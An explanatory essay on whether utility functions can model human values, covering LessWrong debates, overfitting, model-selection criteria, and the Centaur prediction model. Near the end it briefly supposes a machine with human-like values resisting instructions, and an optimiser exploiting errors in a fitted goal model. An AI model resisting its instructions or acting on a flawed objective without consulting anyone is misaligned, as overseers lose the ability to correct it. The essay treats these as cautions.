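A model with more scales, weights and interactions can match a person's values more closely, but it needs more information and may be flexible enough to fit almost anyone. In 2010 the LessWrong commenter timtyler argued that a utility function can always be as accurate as a rival model, because we can turn the rival into a utility function.

### Wrapping a model in a utility function

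Any program M that predicts what a person will do next can be turned into one that maximises utility. At each moment, the new program lists the actions open to her, gives a utility of 1 to the one M predicts and 0 to the others, and chooses the action with the highest utility, so it behaves exactly like M. timtyler concluded that utility functions can represent any computable agent, meaning any agent whose behaviour a computer program could reproduce. The utility function needn't be very complex, since this construction adds only a little to the shortest program that reproduces the agent's behaviour.

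This is correct, but M still computes every choice. pjeby compared the argument to praising a new file format because it needs only a few more bytes than the old one to store the same information. pjeby wrote that a utility function "isn't actually compressing anything" if it has to contain a person's whole way of thinking. When someone asked what wrapping was good for, timtyler answered that it lets us compare very different agents, such as a person and a machine. But a wrapped function assigns only ones and zeros, so we would have to look at the programs inside to find out how two agents differ.

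Another commenter asked whether a wrapped function could give the utility of hypothetical scenarios or be used to calculate expected utility. It can't do either by itself. Suppose M predicts that Ben will stay in and tidy the drawer. Staying in gets 1, while going to the party and walking there barefoot in the snow both get 0. To find out which of those two he prefers, we have to run M again with only those options. We also can't average the numbers to work out what a 50% chance of the party is worth to him, because they are scores for his actions rather than for outcomes.

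The three numbers in Ana's holiday function predict her choice between any two lotteries over the three holidays, including lotteries she has never seen. A useful utility function must be shorter than a record of the behaviour it describes, and its numbers must stay stable enough across situations to predict new cases.

A record of 1,000 yes-or-no choices takes 1,000 bits to store, one for each answer. If a rule predicts 90% of the choices and its mistakes are scattered at random, we can store the rule and a coded list of its mistakes instead. The list takes about 470 bits, so the rule saves space if we can state it in fewer than 530 bits, and expressing it as a utility function only makes it longer.

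### The defence of simple models

timtyler was commenting on the 2010 post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, whose author suggested a more detailed model called decision field theory. In this theory, a person's attention moves between the possible payoffs of each action and gradually builds up a preference, until one action reaches a threshold and she takes it. Someone in a hurry has a low threshold and tends to stick with the status quo. With more time, she is more likely to find a better option. The theory also treats good and bad differently. As a person gets closer to acting, rewards and punishments both influence her more, but the influence of punishments grows faster.

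An ordinary utility function does not include time pressure, so the extra parts may be useful for predicting hurried decisions. One commenter objected that a model is useful only if it predicts better than the alternatives. The commenter wrote that microeconomics predicts behaviour quite well from very simple assumptions, while the tests of decision field theory seemed to come from artificial laboratory tasks.

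In another discussion that year, a participant defended utility maximisation as a rough description of important decisions, arguing that people try harder to be rational when a lot is at stake. pjeby replied that even careful calculations depend on what a person happens to consider. Someone choosing a car might weigh different features from one day to the next. Neither measured how much accuracy a simple model loses, or how much a complicated one would recover.

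### Fitting the past and predicting the future

More detail can make predictions worse. Suppose Eva gives each of four outings one score for good and another for bad, and tells us the most she would pay for each outing. She values an outing at £1 for every point of good minus £1 for every point of bad, but her mood raises or lowers each price she gives by £1.

One model subtracts bad from good. A two-component model weights good and bad separately, and the weights that best fit her answers are 1.5 for good and 2 for bad.

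| Outing | Good, bad | Eva's answer | Subtraction | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past 1 | 2, 1 | £2 | £1 | £1 |
| Past 2 | 4, 2 | £3 | £2 | £2 |
| Past 3 | 6, 3 | £2 | £3 | £3 |
| Past 4 | 8, 5 | £2 | £3 | £2 |
| New 1 | 8, 2 | £5 | £6 | £8 |
| New 2 | 6, 6 | £1 | £0 | −£3 |

The two-component model fits the past answers better than subtraction does, with squared errors that total 3 instead of 4. On the new outings, however, its squared errors total 25, compared with 2 for subtraction.

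In the first three outings, good was always exactly twice as high as bad, so many pairs of weights fit them equally well. Only the fourth outing could distinguish those pairs, and Eva's mood lowered that answer by £1. A passing mood therefore led the model to give bad more weight than good, an error statisticians call overfitting. With hundreds of more varied outings, the moods would mostly average out and both weights would come close to 1. If bad really did matter more to Eva, the larger record would show it.

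Researchers often guard against overfitting by adding a penalty for each parameter, or number that a model takes from the data. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 points per parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds the natural logarithm of the number of observations, which is about 1.39 for four observations. If we know that Eva's answers typically vary by £1, we can add these penalties directly to the squared errors. Subtraction has no fitted parameters, so it scores 4 on both criteria. The two-component model scores 3 + 4 = 7 on AIC and about 3 + 2.8 = 5.8 on BIC. Lower scores are better, so both criteria correctly favor subtraction. Another method, cross-validation, fits each model to part of the data and tests it on the rest.

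The number of parameters in a model can be a misleading measure of its flexibility. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) shows this with simulated valuations of 50 gambles. Some of the data followed expected utility theory, and the rest followed a rival model in which each extra pound is worth the same but people distort probabilities. Both models had two parameters. When expected utility had produced the data, AIC and BIC identified it only 48% of the time, and cross-validation 68%. Expected utility's two parameters have nearly the same effect, while the rival's have different effects, so the rival can fit a wider range of data, including random noise.

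Cueva's alternative offers a way to test pjeby's complaint about compression. It uses minimum description length (MDL), which chooses the model that gives the shortest total description of the data. That total includes a penalty that grows with the range of possible data the model could have fitted. The penalty was 1.88 for expected utility and 5.12 for the rival model, and MDL identified the true model 99% of the time, whichever of the two it was.

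The choice of penalty matters a lot for models that treat good and bad separately. Cueva also reanalysed valuations from 179 people in Zurich, each of whom had valued 25 gambles over gains and 25 over losses. Some of the candidate models had separate parameters for how steeply value levels off as gains and losses grow:

| Criterion | People best described by a model with one parameter, for distorted probabilities | People best described by a model with separate curves for gains and losses |
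|---|---|---|
| AIC | 29 | 84 |
| BIC | 49 | 45 |
| Cross-validation | 26 | 87 |
| MDL | 86 | 16 |

Separate curves are worth keeping for nearly half of these people by one criterion, but for fewer than one in ten by another. No gamble combined a gain with a loss, so this result doesn't measure how people weigh good against bad within one option.

### Completeness and restrictiveness

A model's error is hard to interpret without knowing how small the error could be. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) therefore compares each model's error with the error of a simple rule and the error of the best possible prediction. A model's completeness is the share of the gap between those two errors that it closes.

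They used 8,906 valuations from the same 179 people. For each gamble, a person had stated the sure amount that was worth as much to them as the gamble. The simple rule predicted the gamble's average payout and had an average squared error of 103.81. The best prediction was the average answer that other people gave for the same gamble, with an error of 65.58. That leaves 38.23 points that a theory could explain:

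- Expected utility had an error of 99.67. It removed 4.14 points, so it was 11% complete.
- Prospect theory had an error of 67.38. It removed 36.43 points, so it was 95% complete.

Most of the error remained even under prospect theory, because people gave different answers about the same gamble and the model predicted one answer for everyone. So a theory can be nearly complete for the average person and still predict individuals badly. Fudenberg and colleagues also warn that the figure might not hold for other gambles, since all the ones tested had only two possible outcomes.

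A theory might also score high on completeness only because it can fit any data. To check this, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, generated 100 random sets of valuations, constrained only by basic rules such as preferring a gamble with bigger prizes and better odds, and fitted each theory to them. Restrictiveness is the average error left after fitting, as a share of the simple rule's error. A theory that can fit every random set scores 0, and one that never improves on the simple rule scores 1.

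This table covers the gambles over gains:

| Model | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| Prospect theory with distorted probabilities only | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Prospect theory with a value curve and simpler probability distortion | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Full prospect theory | 0.95 | 0.29 |

Full prospect theory would be about 71% complete even on random valuations, so much of its success comes from flexibility. Dropping the value curve lowers completeness by only four percentage points and makes the theory much more restrictive. The third model is worse than the second on both measures. Choosing between expected utility and the second model requires a judgment about how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, because expected utility rules out more and the second model predicts better. A wrapped model that we can adjust to fit any behaviour would score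 1 for completeness and 0 for restrictiveness.

However, researchers who use prospect theory usually also know roughly what its parameter values should be from earlier studies. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Einsiedler (2026) drew the parameters from those studies instead of fitting them to the new data. Prospect theory then kept 66% of its completeness, falling from 0.972 to 0.641. Expected utility kept 85%, falling from 0.616 to 0.521. (These figures are higher than those in the table partly because Einsiedler's simple rule, which guesses the midpoint between the two prizes, is easier to beat.) With parameters drawn at random from the whole range that researchers consider possible, both theories predicted worse than the midpoint rule.

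Including the usual parameter values also makes prospect theory the more restrictive of the two (0.956 compared with 0.877 on Einsiedler's version of the measure). It then both predicts better and rules out more, so there is no longer a trade-off between the theories. These results come from 25 gambles in one experiment, but they are a good reason to judge a theory by the parameter values people would actually use with it.

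### What large datasets favour

A flexible model needs enough data to tell a pattern from noise. Bourgin (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, argued that ordinary machine learning had struggled to predict risky choices mainly because the datasets were too small. One remedy was to give a neural network a starting point by training it first on artificial choices from existing psychological theories. The other was a larger dataset, with more than 240,000 human judgements on over 13,000 problems.

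Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used 9,831 problems, each a choice between two gambles. They didn't assume a particular curve for utility. Instead, they let a neural network find the best one while keeping the structure of each theory, then relaxed that structure step by step. They tested every version on about 1,000 problems that it hadn't seen:

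| Model | Problems where it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unrestricted, context-dependent network | 84.81% |

The first two models give each gamble a value that doesn't depend on the other gamble, while the unrestricted network can use all the information about both. The network predicted choices better, which is evidence for pjeby's premise that values change with context. The biggest improvement came from letting the value of a payoff depend on the payoffs in the other gamble. But a single utility function already predicted the majority's choice in more than four out of five problems, and removing every restriction added only 3.4 percentage points.

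The mixture recovers most of that gain and is still fairly easy to understand. It has two utility functions and two ways of distorting probabilities, and the pair of gambles determines how much weight each gets. One of the utility functions counts losses more heavily than gains. When one gamble is better in every respect, the model instead uses a fixed probability that people will pick the worse one. The mixture also needed less data than the unrestricted network.

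Peterson and colleagues also tried a version of prospect theory that distorts probabilities differently for gains and losses. It beat the version with one distortion when they trained both on as little data as earlier studies had, but did slightly worse with the full dataset. The full-dataset result is weak evidence against treating gains and losses separately because, unlike the other version, the one with separate distortions can't predict that people will choose a gamble that is worse in every respect, which they sometimes do.

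Context also matters when people have to anticipate one another. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks on choices in more than 2,400 two-player games. The networks predicted the choices better than existing theories, and the results suggested that people reason differently in different games.

### Centaur and its critics

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach from gambles to psychology experiments in general. The researchers further trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on descriptions of 160 experiments, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They called the resulting model Centaur.

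In their main test, Binz and colleagues used data from the 10% of participants they had held back from training. Centaur predicted these participants' responses better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments they compared. It typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the response a person gave, against 57% for the specialised models. It also did well on some experiments that differed from its training data, including one that changed a familiar task about spaceships into a story about magic carpets and another that had three options instead of two.

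Critics question how far this success extends. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on a card-sorting task that wasn't in its training data. A specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur did the task itself, it kept following old rules more often than people did.

Other critics doubt that good predictions would explain anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing a mechanism of thought, and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, whether or not people produced it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that matching people's responses can't show that a system reaches them in a human way. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted human players in economic games with 64% accuracy, but artificial players with only 35%. This shows that its training made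 it specific to people, but it doesn't answer the objection about mechanisms.

A model can also produce reasons that explain little. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) trained a language model to reason in words about which gamble people would choose. The mechanisms in its output include framing and reference points, but also delay discounting and social norms, even though the example problem is a choice between sums of money with no delay and no other people involved. With dozens of mechanisms available, a model can produce a reason for almost any choice.

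Centaur could serve as the program M in timtyler's argument. Wrapping it would give a utility function that predicts a wide range of human choices, but we still couldn't tell from the function what anyone wants.

### How much detail for which purpose

The right level of detail depends on what the model is for. A very simple model is often enough to predict markets, because individual quirks partly cancel out in a crowd and some predictions hold even if nobody maximises anything. Suppose each shopper has £10 and spends a random share of it on apples, £5 on average. If apples cost £1 each, the average shopper buys five, and if they cost £2, the average shopper buys two and a half. Demand falls as the price rises, as the textbooks predict. The success of simple economics is therefore weak evidence that individuals have utility functions. Quirks that most people share don't cancel out, so a shop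 needs a model that includes context to predict how customers will react to the words "last chance".

Health services have a different reason to want one number. They have to compare a hip operation with an asthma drug under a single budget. Health economists usually give full health a value of 1 and death a value of 0, then multiply the value of a state of health by the years spent in it. Raising someone from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years is worth 2 years of full health. States that people consider worse than death can have values below zero.

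Finding these numbers may still require a detailed model of how people answer questions. One method is the gamble we used to find Ana's utilities. A patient with a chronic illness compares staying as she is with a gamble between full health and death, and says what chance of full health would make the two equally good. Suppose her state is really worth 0.7 to her, but she gives losses from that state double weight when she considers a gamble. She will be indifferent when the chance of full health is about 82%, because the expected gain, 0.82 × 0.3, is then about equal to the doubled expected loss, 2 × 0.18 × 0.7. An analyst who ignores loss aversion will record her state as 0.82 and underestimate how much a cure would help her. But if she would stand by the extra weight on losses, correcting for it might remove something she cares about.

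Someone advising one person can't rely on quirks cancelling out. In Einsiedler's analysis, expected utility predicted individuals worse than a method that used no information about the person. Peterson and colleagues improved their mixture's predictions by adjusting it to each participant. Its average squared error was then 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard form of prospect theory. But an adviser usually has only a short record of a client's choices, as we had with Eva, and a short record makes overfitting likely. An adviser can ask questions instead. Dan's doctor doesn't need to use his past choices to infer how much Dan minds pain, and can show him the benefit and harm of each treatment separately and let him decide.

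pjeby was most worried about machines. Building an AI that ranks everything by one number would throw away information about what people value, pjeby argued, and this would matter most where lives were at stake. Another participant replied that a machine shouldn't share ordinary human values in the first place, since it might then resist instructions and demand the vote. It would be better for the machine to treat people and their goals as part of the world it has to model. That would still leave it needing a good model of those goals.

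A machine may need one model to predict people and another to decide what to do for them. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) calls a model that predicts human decisions a "forward model". Such a model should include people's mistakes. For example, a car that predicts what pedestrians will do has to allow for those who step out without looking. A model of what people want should leave out many of those mistakes, or the machine will help the hungry office worker order chocolate for next week even if he wouldn't approve of it after lunch.

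Errors in a model of goals also become more serious when a machine searches many options for the best one. With the weights fitted to Eva's answers, an outing with 5 for good and 0 for bad scores 7.5, and one with 10 for good and 4 for bad scores 7. Eva would value the first at £5 and the second at £6, so the machine would choose the wrong one. The more outings it searches, the more likely it is to find one that scores well only because the weights are wrong. A simple function can also fail by leaving out something that matters, because protecting that thing would not raise the score.

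The same concern came up in the comments on *Distinctions when discussing utility functions*. A reader suggested that the most dangerous AI design would be one that maximises a fixed utility function. The post's author replied that many uses of utility functions are harmless, such as a list of how much donors should value a year of life for each kind of animal. People using such a list can ignore it when it leads to an absurd conclusion. A machine that acts on the list without asking anyone needs either a much more faithful list or a way to recognise when the list no longer applies.
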